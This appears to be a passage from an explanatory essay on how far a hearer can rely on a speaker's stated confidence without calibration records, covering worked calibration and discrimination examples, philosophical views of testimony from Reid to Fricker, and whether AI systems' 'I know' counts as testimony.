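# How much weight self-reported confidence deserves without calibration evidence

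## What a claim to know tells a hearer, and what calibration would add

Stated confidence is what a speaker says about how sure it is, whether in words ("I know", "I am fairly sure") or as a number ("95%"). Doctors, witnesses, weather forecasters and AI systems all express it, and hearers rely on it when they cannot check a claim. How much weight it deserves depends on how often the speaker is right when it expresses that much confidence. Usually the hearer has no record of this and has to judge the statement alone. Philosophers have argued about the general problem since David Hume and Thomas Reid took opposite sides in the eighteenth century, and meteorologists, psychologists and AI researchers have measured parts of it.

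Suppose a woman inherits a box of old coins and wants to know which are genuine. An adviser picks up one coin, calls it genuine and adds, "I know." A second adviser does the same with another coin. Nobody has ever compared either adviser's verdicts with a laboratory's. One adviser's "I know" may be much more reliable than the other's.

### Base accuracy, calibration and discrimination

She might first want to know an adviser's base accuracy, which is how often he is right about coins of this kind, whatever confidence he expresses. An adviser with a base accuracy of 70% is worth listening to even if he always expresses the same confidence.

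Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are true. The standard definition comes from weather forecasting. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events he gives a 30 percent probability occur in the long run. Discrimination is how much higher a speaker's stated confidence is when he is right than when he is wrong. The hearer needs discrimination to decide which coins to sell now and which to send to the laboratory.

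A speaker can have perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. An adviser who says "70%" about every coin and is right about 70% of them gives a hearer no help in choosing between two coins. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes a scale of well-calibrated experts, from a "useless" forecaster who repeats the hearer's own prior probability to a perfect one who says only 0 or 1 and is always correct. DeGroot's rule of thumb for the experts in between is that the best are those whose predictions the hearer is least able to guess beforehand.

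Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a simple example. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem that further weakens calibration as a test of expertise. It shows that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a mechanical procedure and ignoring everything he knows about weather.

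The opposite failing, good discrimination with poor calibration, is easier to correct. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has sorted the days perfectly but given the wrong probabilities. Anyone with his record can correct them by reading his 75% as 100% and his 25% as 0%. Zhu and Ebert make the general point in their notes on forecast verification that statistical correction can, in principle, always repair calibration but cannot supply discrimination that the forecasts lack. However, the correction requires a record, which the woman with the coins does not have.

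### What "I know" is worth from each adviser

Three quantities fix what an adviser's "I know" should do to her opinion. Let a be his base accuracy, h the rate at which he says "I know" when he is right, and f the rate at which he says it when he is wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(right | says "I know") = a·h / (a·h + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose both advisers are right about 70% of coins, so that a = 0.7. The first, a confident man, says "I know" on 90% of the occasions when he is right and 80% of those when he is wrong. Over 1,000 coins he says it 870 times, and 630 of those verdicts, or about 72%, are correct. Hearing him say "I know" therefore justifies raising her confidence in his verdict only from 0.70 to 0.72.

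The second adviser says "I know" sparingly, on 60% of the occasions when he is right and only 5% of those when he is wrong. Over 1,000 coins, he says it 435 times and is right 420 of those times, or about 97%. Hearing him say it therefore raises her confidence in his answer from 0.70 to 0.97.

The two advisers differ in their likelihood ratio, h/f, which measures how much more often a speaker says "I know" when right than when wrong. It is 1.125 for the first adviser and 12 for the second. When an adviser says "I know", the hearer should multiply the odds that he is right by this ratio. An accuracy of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying those by 12 gives 28 to 1. Only the ratio matters, so a third adviser who said "I know" a tenth as often as the second, both when right and when wrong, would deserve just as much belief when he did say it. The ratio can also be below 1. If a man says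 "I know" on 60% of his correct verdicts and 80% of his mistaken ones, hearing it should lower her confidence from 0.7 to about 0.64.

Base accuracy matters even when the adviser discriminates well. Suppose the box also holds a batch of much harder coins, on which both men are right only 30% of the time, and assume, generously, that h and f stay the same. The second adviser's "I know" now raises her confidence that he is right from 0.30 to about 0.84, compared with 0.97 on the easier coins. The first adviser's raises it to about 0.33. So a figure for how likely a speaker is to be right when he says "I know" applies only to a particular kind of question, and someone who uses it for harder questions will trust him too much.

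A hearer who has only this one answer cannot work out these quantities from the adviser's tone, because they are facts about his other answers. Even if she knew that both men were right 70% of the time, she would not know whether she was talking to the first or the second, and so whether "I know" raised the probability that he was right from 0.70 to only 0.72 or to 0.97. She could average over the two types, but she would first have to find out how common each was.

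For confidence given as a number, researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect sorting. The first adviser scores 0.55 and the second about 0.78. The first adviser's score is realistic, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60 for the stated confidence of the language models it tested.

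*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision systems, reports the kind of calibration evidence that a hearer lacks when she has only a claim to know. In its Portuguese test, 724 of the 728 answers given with a confidence of 1.00 were correct (99.45%, with a 95% interval of 98.60% to 99.85%). A hearer who gets another answer at 1.00, to a question like those in the test, knows to within about a percentage point how likely it is to be correct. She still can't tell from the confidence whether her answer is one of the rare errors, because the four wrong answers also had a confidence of 1.00.

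### Scoring a record

When a record exists, two scores commonly summarize it. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Zero is the best possible score on both.

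Four speakers answer the same five questions. All of them get the first three right and the last two wrong, so each has an accuracy of 60%, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

| Speaker | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
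| D | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Speaker A says 0.9 three times and is right twice, a gap of about 0.23. He says 0.6 twice and is right once, a gap of 0.10. Weighting the gaps by three fifths and two fifths gives an ECE of 0.18. His Brier score is the average of his squared errors, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16, 0.81 and 0.36, which is 0.27. The 0.81 comes from his one wrong answer at 0.9 and is larger than the other four combined.

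Anyone who chose among these speakers by ECE alone would pick B, who has a perfect ECE but whose confidence carries no information about which answers to trust. C's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones every time, yet he has a worse ECE than A. ECE also depends on how the scorer groups the answers, as *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If all five of C's answers go into one group, his average confidence and his accuracy are both 0.6, and his ECE falls from 0.24 to 0.

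The Brier score avoids the grouping problem, but it mixes calibration with discrimination. Foster and Hart write it as the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated value and the frequency of right answers given at that value. The refinement score is the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same stated value, and it is low when the speaker separates right answers from wrong ones. B and D both have a Brier score of 0.24, but all of B's comes from refinement, because he lumps right and wrong answers together, and all of D's comes from calibration, because he separates them perfectly but labels the two groups 0.51 and 0.49. A hearer with both records could relabel D's groups and have a flawless guide, but she could not improve on B's stated values. ffrench-Constant and colleagues are therefore a little loose in treating a lower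 Brier score as better calibration, since that inference is safe only between speakers who separate right from wrong answers equally well.

When he introduced the score, Brier (1950) warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are. One must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%. He illustrated the score with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.42. Brier's version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large as those used here.

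### "I know" and "I am sure"

So far "I know" has served as a signal that a speaker gives more or less often, and "I am sure" would have worked equally well. But "I know" implies that the claim is true, while "I am sure" reports the speaker's state of mind. If the coin turns out to be a forgery, an adviser who said "I am sure it is genuine" may still have been sure, but one who said "I know it is genuine" did not know.

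Austin (1946) observed in *Other Minds* that people challenge claims to know and claims to believe differently. They ask "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe?", but hardly ever "Why do you know?" or "How do you believe?" If the answer is poor, someone who claimed to believe is told that he ought not to believe on such evidence, while someone who claimed to know is told that he doesn't know. Being sure is like believing in this respect, so a poor answer casts doubt on whether a person knows but not on whether he is sure.

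If the speaker knows the coin is genuine, then it is, but he can say he knows without knowing. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein denied that anyone can infer "It is so" from another person's utterance "I know it is so", even if the utterance is not a lie. An honest speaker can be mistaken about whether he knows, which is why people say "I thought I knew". In the notation above, the probability that he is right given that he knows is 1, while the probability that he is right given that he *says* he knows is determined by a, h and f.

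The choice of phrase may still be some evidence. A speaker who says "I know" only when he could answer Austin's question might well have a lower f than one who says it for emphasis. But a hearer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a given speaker uses it that way.

### Four views of an untested claim

The advisers' verdicts are testimony in the broad sense used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, which covers any case of one person telling another something, in a courtroom or elsewhere. Most accounts of testimony agree that a hearer can lose the right to believe it because of a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a reason for belief. A defeater can do this in two ways. It can support the opposite conclusion, as a laboratory report that the coin contains a modern alloy would, however good the adviser is. It can also show that the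 adviser is unreliable in the case at hand while leaving open whether the coin is genuine, as would the news that he examined it in bad light without his glasses. Even a long and excellent record would not help much then, because he earned it in better conditions.

The case is harder when the hearer has neither a defeater nor a track record to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of hearing that your team won. If the news comes from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, you are clearly justified in believing it. This is much less clear if it comes from a stranger you have no reason to doubt and no reason to think reliable. Both coin advisers are strangers in this sense, and there are four main answers to how much weight their "I know" deserves.

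Default trust, or anti-reductionism, holds that the hearer may believe what an adviser tells her unless she has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the claim or its source. The evidence-first view, or reductionism, holds that she also needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. A third view bases the weight of the claim on the adviser's stated grounds, meaning his answer to "How do you know?", and on its error conditions, the circumstances in which his way of judging would go wrong. A fourth view gives his confidence only as much weight as measured error rates can support. Those rates can be his own or those of a reference class, a group of tested speakers, questions and conditions similar enough to his to stand in for them.

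## The first view: a claim to know deserves trust unless something counts against it

Defenders of default trust accept that speakers make mistakes and tell lies, but they think a hearer should trust a speaker unless there is reason to suspect a mistake or a lie in the particular case. Most of them, with Austin as the main exception, wrote about plain assertions ("the coin is genuine") and said little about stated confidence, so their arguments apply to "I know" only by extension.

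### Reid on believing people and believing one's senses

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, set out this view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* of 1764. He thought nature had given people two matching dispositions. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, by which he meant saying what one really thinks. The principle of credulity, as quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, is "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others".

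Reid argued that credulity is innate because it is strongest in small children, who have checked nothing, and shrinks as they meet liars. If people learned to trust testimony by finding it accurate, their trust would grow with their reason and experience. Reid gave himself as an example, in a passage available in modernised English from Early Modern Texts. He believed his parents and teachers before he knew what a lie was, and he thought he would have learned almost nothing otherwise.

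An innate tendency could still be a bad guide, so Reid needed a further argument, which he drew from perception. A sceptic asks why he believes in the tree he sees, given that reason has not shown his sight to be reliable. Reid replies by asking why he should trust reason more than perception, when both "came out of the same workshop". Derek Brookes explains the reasoning in his introduction to the critical edition of *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1997). Anyone who tests perception by experience has to use perception to collect the results, and anyone who tries to prove it reliable by argument has to trust reasoning first, without proof. Someone who trusts one faculty without proof has no good reason to demand proof of the others. If the same holds for testimony, a hearer may rely on it without first proving that people are reliable.

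Adding testimony to the list is the weakest step, for a reason Reid himself gave. He observed that experience strengthens people's trust in their senses, because the laws of nature are constant, but weakens their trust in other people, who sometimes deceive them. As an adult, he gave his trust "thoughtfully" to those whose honesty he had experienced. His argument is therefore strongest for children and others who cannot yet check anything. The woman with the coins has met confident people before, and Reid would expect her to use what she learned from them.

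In *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, Antoni Diller restates Reid's idea as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override as they grow up. He sees no reason to think everyone learns the same grounds for overriding it. Two buyers who both follow the rule could therefore hear the same adviser, and only one might believe him.

### Coady on learning a language

C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that reports can't be wholly unreliable, because if they were, nobody could learn a language from other speakers. Children learn what "tree" means by hearing people say it when trees are around, and an explorer learns an unknown language the same way. Coady imagined a community of Martians whose reports match the facts no better than chance. An explorer could never work out what their words meant, and Coady doubted that their utterances would count as reports. Since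 people do learn languages from one another, their reports must match the facts to a considerable extent.

This is most convincing for simple reports about things in plain view, which are the ones learners use. It gives little reason to trust claims about rare coins. A community could teach the word "genuine" with easy examples and then misjudge most of the difficult ones. On the hard batch described earlier, both advisers were right only 30% of the time, even though anyone would have understood them easily.

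The argument gives even less support to trusting "I know", because children could learn what the phrase means even if overconfidence were widespread. They have to learn that people who say it are claiming to be right, but they can learn this partly from corrections such as "You didn't know, you only thought you did", which are needed only when someone says "I know" and is wrong.

Coady also argued that the alternative to default trust requires too much of hearers. Suppose a hearer wants proof that people generally speak the truth before she believes any of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the problem, she might use Bill's word to confirm what Alice said, but then she needs Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, and so on, until she reasons in a circle or runs out of people. She could check the facts herself, but nobody has time to confirm more than a tiny part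 of what others have told them about history, medicine or biology.

That is a good argument against demanding proof about testimony in general. The woman's problem is much smaller, since she could send ten of the coins to a laboratory and compare the results with each adviser's verdicts. She would still be taking the laboratory's word, so Coady is right that she can't avoid trusting someone she hasn't checked herself, but that isn't a reason to trust any particular adviser.

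### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious argument for default trust in his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*. His Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge thought that this followed from the nature of reason, without any evidence about how often people are right. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

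1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. Only a being with beliefs and intentions, which uses reasons, produces meaningful claims about the world.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Such a being has perception, memory and reasoning, which give it mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and help it to correct its mistakes.
3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, although other information can outweigh it.

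Graham admits that for a long time he did not see why a rational being should tell the truth, since lying can serve its interests. Burge answers that reason has a function of presenting the truth, regardless of personal interests. A liar may do what is best for himself, but he goes against that function, so he is not fully rational. A hearer with no special reason to suspect a lie may presume that the speaker is in an ordinary situation, where his interests do not conflict with telling the truth.

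Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from reason alone. He objects that things often have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, and it can keep rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. A baseball player who hits .350 is one of the best in the league, even though he fails in most of his attempts. So even if reason has the function of telling others the truth, it doesn't follow that rational speakers do so most of the time. Graham also points out that much testimony passes on what people have perceived, and that by 2003 Burge had given up his earlier claim that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions.

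In a passage that Graham quotes, Burge held that people who are using their reason do not make claims about things they are not competent to judge. This is the most doubtful premise when confidence is untested, because people can avoid such claims only if they can tell where their competence ends. An overconfident adviser is willing to avoid questions that are beyond him but doesn't recognise them.

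Even if the argument works, a hearer can be entitled to believe a speaker without knowing how reliable he is. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, a belief-forming ability gives entitlement if it is working properly and is reliable in normal conditions, and the hearer keeps that entitlement if she leaves those conditions without noticing. So a woman who believes a thoroughly incompetent adviser, with no clue that he is incompetent, is still entitled to her belief. This is reasonable, because she has done nothing wrong. But it means she could be equally entitled to believe both of her advisers, even though one is right 97% of the time when he says "I know" and the other only 72%. She needs to know that difference if she is deciding how much to pay for a coin.

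The gap is clearer when confidence is given as a number. If an adviser says "I am 95% sure" that the coin is genuine, he is making a claim about his own state of mind. Default trust entitles his listener to believe that claim, and it may well be correct. But to adopt 95% as her own probability that the coin is genuine, she must also assume that he is calibrated, and Reid, Coady and Burge give her no argument for that assumption.

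### "I know" and "I promise"

Reid thought language served mainly to carry out social acts. *Thomas Reid on Linguistics and Philosophy of Language* (2025) treats him as a forerunner of speech-act theory, the study of what people do by saying things, such as promising or warning. Austin, who founded the modern version of that theory, held in *Other Minds* that people are entitled to trust others unless they have a concrete reason not to. He compared talking to playing a competitive game, which people can do only if each assumes the other is trying to win.

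Austin also thought that "I know" does something that a plain assertion does not, and he compared it with "I promise". A person cannot properly say "I promise I will, but I may fail", or "I know it is so, but I may be wrong". To claim to know, he must have no concrete reason to think he is mistaken in this case, but he need not be infallible. Someone who says "I know" gives others his word and his authority, and they can blame him if he turns out to be wrong, whereas someone who says "I am sure" speaks only for himself, and others can take it or leave it. Austin added that a hearer who is told "I know" can then say "I know" too, at second hand.

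Philosophers have mostly rejected Austin's comparison of "I know" with "I promise". Saying "I promise to pay you" in the right circumstances is enough to make a promise, even if the speaker never pays, but saying "I know this coin is genuine" is not enough to make it knowledge, since the coin may be a forgery. *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2020) collects some of the harsher verdicts. Peter Geach called Austin's treatment "valueless", and Marie McGinn thought ten minutes' reflection would have exposed the mistake. Mark Kaplan's version of the objection is that when people find out that something they claimed to know is false, they conclude that they never knew it.

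Vaccarino Bremner replies that Austin agreed with this. He wrote that people are often right to *say* they know when they later turn out to have been mistaken. He was writing about the act of claiming to know and the commitment it carries, which a speaker can make properly and still be wrong. She adds that promising is similar. A man who promises what he never intended to do has promised in one sense but, in another sense that Austin recognised, has not. De Lara likewise calls the standard reading a strawman. He says Austin was attacking the positivism of his colleague A. J. Ayer and wanted to show that talk about knowledge carries ethical commitments as well as describing facts.

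Vaccarino Bremner illustrates her defence with a couple, Odile and Hugo. When Hugo looks sadly at his black coffee, Odile tells him there is milk in the refrigerator. He asks if she is sure, and she says, "I know there's milk in the refrigerator." She bought a pint the day before, but Hugo has since used all but a puddle of it for hot chocolate and forgotten. Odile did not know there was milk, but she had good reason to say that she did.

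The example supports Austin's account of what people do when they say "I know", but it also shows that a hearer can learn little about accuracy from that account. Odile was sincere, had a good reason and was prepared to answer for what she said, but there was no milk. The weight Hugo should give her "I know" depends on how often somebody finishes the milk without telling her.

Austin's idea that hearers can pass on the right to say "I know" also risks making one person's judgment look like two. If the woman and the adviser both tell a buyer that they know the coin is genuine, the buyer may think he has heard from two authorities, even though she is only repeating the adviser's judgment and will be wrong if he is.

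### Being told something

Richard Moran developed the idea of giving one's word into a theory of testimony, which philosophers call the assurance view, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and a later book. On this view, a speaker who tells someone that a coin is genuine takes responsibility for the truth of that claim, which gives the listener a reason to believe him that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises one argument for the difference. A man's fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that he was there, whether or not he meant to leave it. An assurance gives the listener a reason to believe only because the speaker intends it to, since nobody can assure another person of something by accident.

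Jennifer Lackey's main objection to the assurance view uses an eavesdropper. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend has assured only you. Yet if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say, it is hard to see how your belief could be better supported than hers. A defender of the view can reply that you, unlike Evelyn, can complain to your friend if the shop is closed and can send her anyone who challenges your belief. This seems right, but a right to complain doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open. The woman with the coins should therefore give what the adviser says he knows the same probability whether she overhears it or he tells her directly, unless he takes more care when he knows that someone is relying on him.

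A rule about assertion also connects a speaker's obligations to the truth of what he says. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one should assert only what one knows. The rule would explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong. It would also explain why a person who holds one ticket in a huge lottery should not say "My ticket lost" before the draw. The ticket will almost certainly lose, but he doesn't know that it will. If everyone followed the rule, every assertion would be true, because nobody can know something false.

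But people can follow Williamson's rule only as well as they can tell what they know. Over 1,000 coins, the confident adviser says "I know" about 240 that he has got wrong, and the sparing adviser says it about 15. Both may be trying equally hard to follow the rule, so knowing that they accept it doesn't help the hearer tell them apart. The rule also makes it harder to say what "I know" adds. If a plain "It is genuine" already requires the adviser to know, then "I *know* it is genuine" only makes the requirement explicit. It might show that he has thought again, as Odile could have done when Hugo asked if she was sure, or he may just be repeating himself more firmly.

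### Honest speakers who are wrong

When a listener believes a speaker, she assumes that he is in a position to know about the matter and that he is not trying to mislead her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) separates these two assumptions. The arguments from veracity, promising and assurance mostly support the second. Reid supposed that even the greatest liars speak the truth a hundred times for every lie. If he was right, nearly all the false things people say are honest mistakes, which a speaker's honesty does not prevent.

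Suppose that half of the confident adviser's mistaken "I know"s in the coin example are bluffs, made to impress when he is unsure, and that holding him accountable stops the bluffs without affecting his correct claims. He then says "I know" in 40% of the cases where he is wrong, down from 80%, and the probability that he is right when he says it rises from 72% to 84%. If he never bluffs, accountability leaves that probability at 72%. Accountability therefore helps most where people exaggerate on purpose or don't bother to check.

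Penalties do not solve the problem either, unless somebody discovers the mistakes. Suppose the adviser gains £1 for every correct "I know" and loses £9 for every mistaken one. He breaks even if he is right 90% of the time, so a sensible adviser will say "I know" only when he thinks his chance of being right is above 90%. An honest adviser who thinks it is 95% will say it. If he is right only 72% of the time and someone tests the coins, he will lose £1.80 per claim on average and should soon become more careful. In the woman's case nobody has tested them, so he has never paid a penalty and may take this as a sign of his skill.

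A hearer can also suspect dishonesty more easily than overconfidence. If the adviser owns the coin and wants to sell it to her, she can see why he might lie, which gives her a reason to doubt him. An honest adviser can be overconfident without a motive, so she may notice nothing that counts against his claim.

Defenders of default trust can reasonably reply that they have always allowed evidence of incompetence to defeat a claim. Some, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require the hearer to stay alert for such evidence. If she learns that coin advisers in general are overconfident, this counts against the adviser's "I know", even if she has heard nothing bad about him personally. It need not count against his verdict, because if she knew his base accuracy, she could ignore the "I know" and still treat the coin as 70% likely to be genuine. This seems the most defensible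 form of the view, and it weakens Elizabeth Fricker's charge that default trust permits gullibility. But defenders who adopt it give up the idea that a claim to know deserves extra trust by default.

### Whether an AI system gives its word

An AI system can produce the sentence "I know that this coin is genuine" as easily as a person can. But it has no childhood in which to develop Reid's principle of veracity, and it is unclear whether it can make promises. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that philosophers disagree about whether such systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do.

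Those who think machines have neither conclude that a machine's output is not testimony, because nobody stands behind it. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller prefer the term "quasi-testimony", partly because a machine lacks the moral standing of a human speaker. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models only continue text in statistically likely ways and form no beliefs about the world. A confident answer then encourages people to accept it without judging it, and they want humans to remain accountable for judgment. On this view, neither the Acceptance Principle nor the assurance view applies to a model's "I know", so the user should treat it like an instrument reading and ask how accurate the instrument is.

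That would not make the output worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lackey's case of Stella, a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately from the textbooks without believing it. Her pupils seem able to learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. If so, a source can be worth relying on even if it does not believe what it produces. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also go too far when they claim that nothing inside the process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. The stated confidence of the models discussed earlier separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the process contained no such difference.

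Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They observe that language models answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that we should take this literally. On their view, answering a question implies knowing things, knowing implies believing, and acting implies having intentions, so they conclude that advanced models have knowledge, beliefs and intentions. If Cappelen and Dever are right, AI systems can assert, and default trust might extend to them. Burge's argument leaves room for this. Graham stresses that it covers any rational source, whether a human, a Martian or "an intelligent blob".

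But the doubt about competence would still apply if the argument were extended to language models. Burge's entitlement depends on reliability in normal conditions, which Graham explains as the conditions in which the ability was formed. For a language model, those would presumably be the kinds of text and tasks on which developers trained it. A user asking about an obscure coin usually can't tell whether the question falls within those conditions. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make a similar point without assuming that AI systems believe anything. They call the output "testimony-like" and observe that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a particular case. They therefore want systems to signal those limits when a user is deciding whether to rely on an answer. A human adviser who wrongly says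 "I know" may also lose his reputation and his customers, while a model seems to risk nothing comparable in the conversation.

The company that makes or deploys a system does have something to lose, which suggests that the company's word is the one that counts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. Karnatak and colleagues also mention an account by Tanchuk and Taylor that spreads responsibility over individuals, tools and institutions.

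If the company is answerable, users have someone to blame, and the company has a reason to reduce errors. But the company gives its word differently from Austin's speaker. When Odile says she knows there is milk, she has thought about that refrigerator. Nobody at the company has looked at the coin, or even at the model's answer. At most, the company can vouch for the model as a manufacturer vouches for a product, knowing that some items will be faulty.

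Such a guarantee could still be evidence of reliability if its terms were strict enough. Suppose a company charges one cent per answer and pays $10 for every wrong answer that the model gives with "I know". If users detect and claim for every error, the company will lose money on those answers if more than one in a thousand are wrong. A company that has measured its model's errors and offers these terms is giving users good evidence of a low error rate. But a user who relies on that evidence is no longer trusting by default, because she has a positive reason to think the source reliable.

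## The second view: the hearer needs evidence about the speaker

Defenders of the evidence-first view think a hearer always needs a positive reason, such as a company's guarantee of its model's answers, to believe what she is told. They disagree about whether the reason must concern the particular speaker or can come from experience of people in general.

### Hume on witnesses

David Hume gave the classic statement of the view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He says that people believe witnesses and historians only because they "are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality (quoted in Shogenji 2006, *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*). On this account, a hearer learns how far to trust reports the same way she learns how often dark clouds bring rain.

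Trust then comes in degrees, and Hume thought it should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, or gain from being believed. He was also suspicious of witnesses who hesitate and of those who insist too violently. So he did not always count confidence in a speaker's favour, although he gave no rule for telling when a witness insists too much.

The usual objection to Hume is Coady's complaint that nobody has checked enough testimony for herself. Shogenji answers Coady's other argument, which is about language learning. An explorer notices that people say "amer" when they taste things that she finds bitter. She can treat "'amer' means bitter, and these people mostly speak the truth" as a single hypothesis, without presuming that they are truthful. Each bitter sample they call "amer" supports both halves of it. If they were not generally truthful, she couldn't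 make sense of what they say. Her success in understanding them is therefore first-hand evidence that they mostly speak the truth, at least about things like bitter food.

Shogenji also considers a traveller who asks a stranger for directions. She knows nothing about him, but she has experience of other strangers, and Hume's followers can say she relies on that experience. This reply works because travellers find out whether directions were right. The woman with the coins has no such experience of coin advisers, since she has never learned whether any of their verdicts were correct.

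### Fricker's duty to monitor

Elizabeth Fricker thinks Hume's followers don't need to show that testimony is generally reliable, as they try to do. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she accepts that nobody can prove this from scratch, because everyone learned a language and much else by simply trusting adults. But she argues that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting one speaker, on one occasion, about one matter. To find those grounds, the hearer may use everything they already believe, including what other people taught them.

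Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is sincere if he believes what he says, and competent on a matter if what he sincerely says about it would be true. Anyone who has mastered a language knows that people sometimes lie and sometimes make honest mistakes. Fricker argues that if a significant share of assertions are false, an assertion alone is not a good enough reason to believe what is asserted. She therefore calls default trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". According to Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010), Fricker later explained that a gullible person is one whose way of responding to testimony fails to screen out falsehoods.

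Fricker's remedy requires the hearer to monitor the speaker throughout a conversation, staying alert enough to notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. She does not expect anyone to vet a stranger before asking him the time. Much of the monitoring is unconscious, and "Well, she seemed perfectly normal" can be an adequate defence of a belief.

While she monitors the speaker, the hearer may assume he is sincere unless something suggests otherwise. She may assume he is competent only on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. On anything else, she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances. Whether an old coin is genuine is not an everyday matter, so on Fricker's view the woman is not yet justified in believing either adviser, however honest he seems.

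Under Fricker's rule, the woman can take an adviser's word that he is sure, since that is a basic fact about himself, like having a headache, but she can't take his word that he knows.

Fricker thinks that understanding why a speaker says what he says is better evidence of his trustworthiness than his track record, and that it should prevail where the two conflict. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the farmer every morning until the morning he killed it. A chicken that understood the farmer's motives would not have relied on his record. Fricker's advice is good for judging motives but much less helpful for detecting overconfidence. The woman has to decide whether an adviser says "I know" because he can tell genuine coins from forgeries or because he wrongly thinks he can. His words and manner fit both explanations equally well, so checking a series of his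 verdicts would help her more than insight into his character.

### Whether default trust can require monitoring too

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that defenders of default trust can demand alertness too. A hearer may then believe a speaker without positive evidence, provided that she would have noticed a reason for doubt had there been one. Goldberg's example, retold by Herbert (2025) in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, is Polyanna, who never imagines that anybody could be lying or mistaken. Erika tells her something that she has no reason to doubt. But Polyanna would have believed it even with excellent reasons for doubt, so Goldberg denies that her belief is justified. He thinks that mental processes protect ordinary people from this fault by constantly comparing what they hear with what they already believe, usually without their noticing.

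Fricker had anticipated this argument, and replied that a right to trust people without assessing them is worth little if it comes with a duty to keep looking for reasons not to trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides may now disagree only about which view should be called "anti-reductionism".

That is roughly true of everyday matters. Both sides allow a hearer to believe a stranger's account of his breakfast if she is alert and notices nothing wrong. But they still disagree about the coins. If the woman listens carefully to an adviser and notices nothing suspicious, she meets Goldberg and Henderson's condition, while Fricker would still require her to learn something about his abilities. An honest adviser who overrates himself gives her nothing suspicious to notice, so only Fricker's extra requirement protects her.

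### Whether monitoring is redundant

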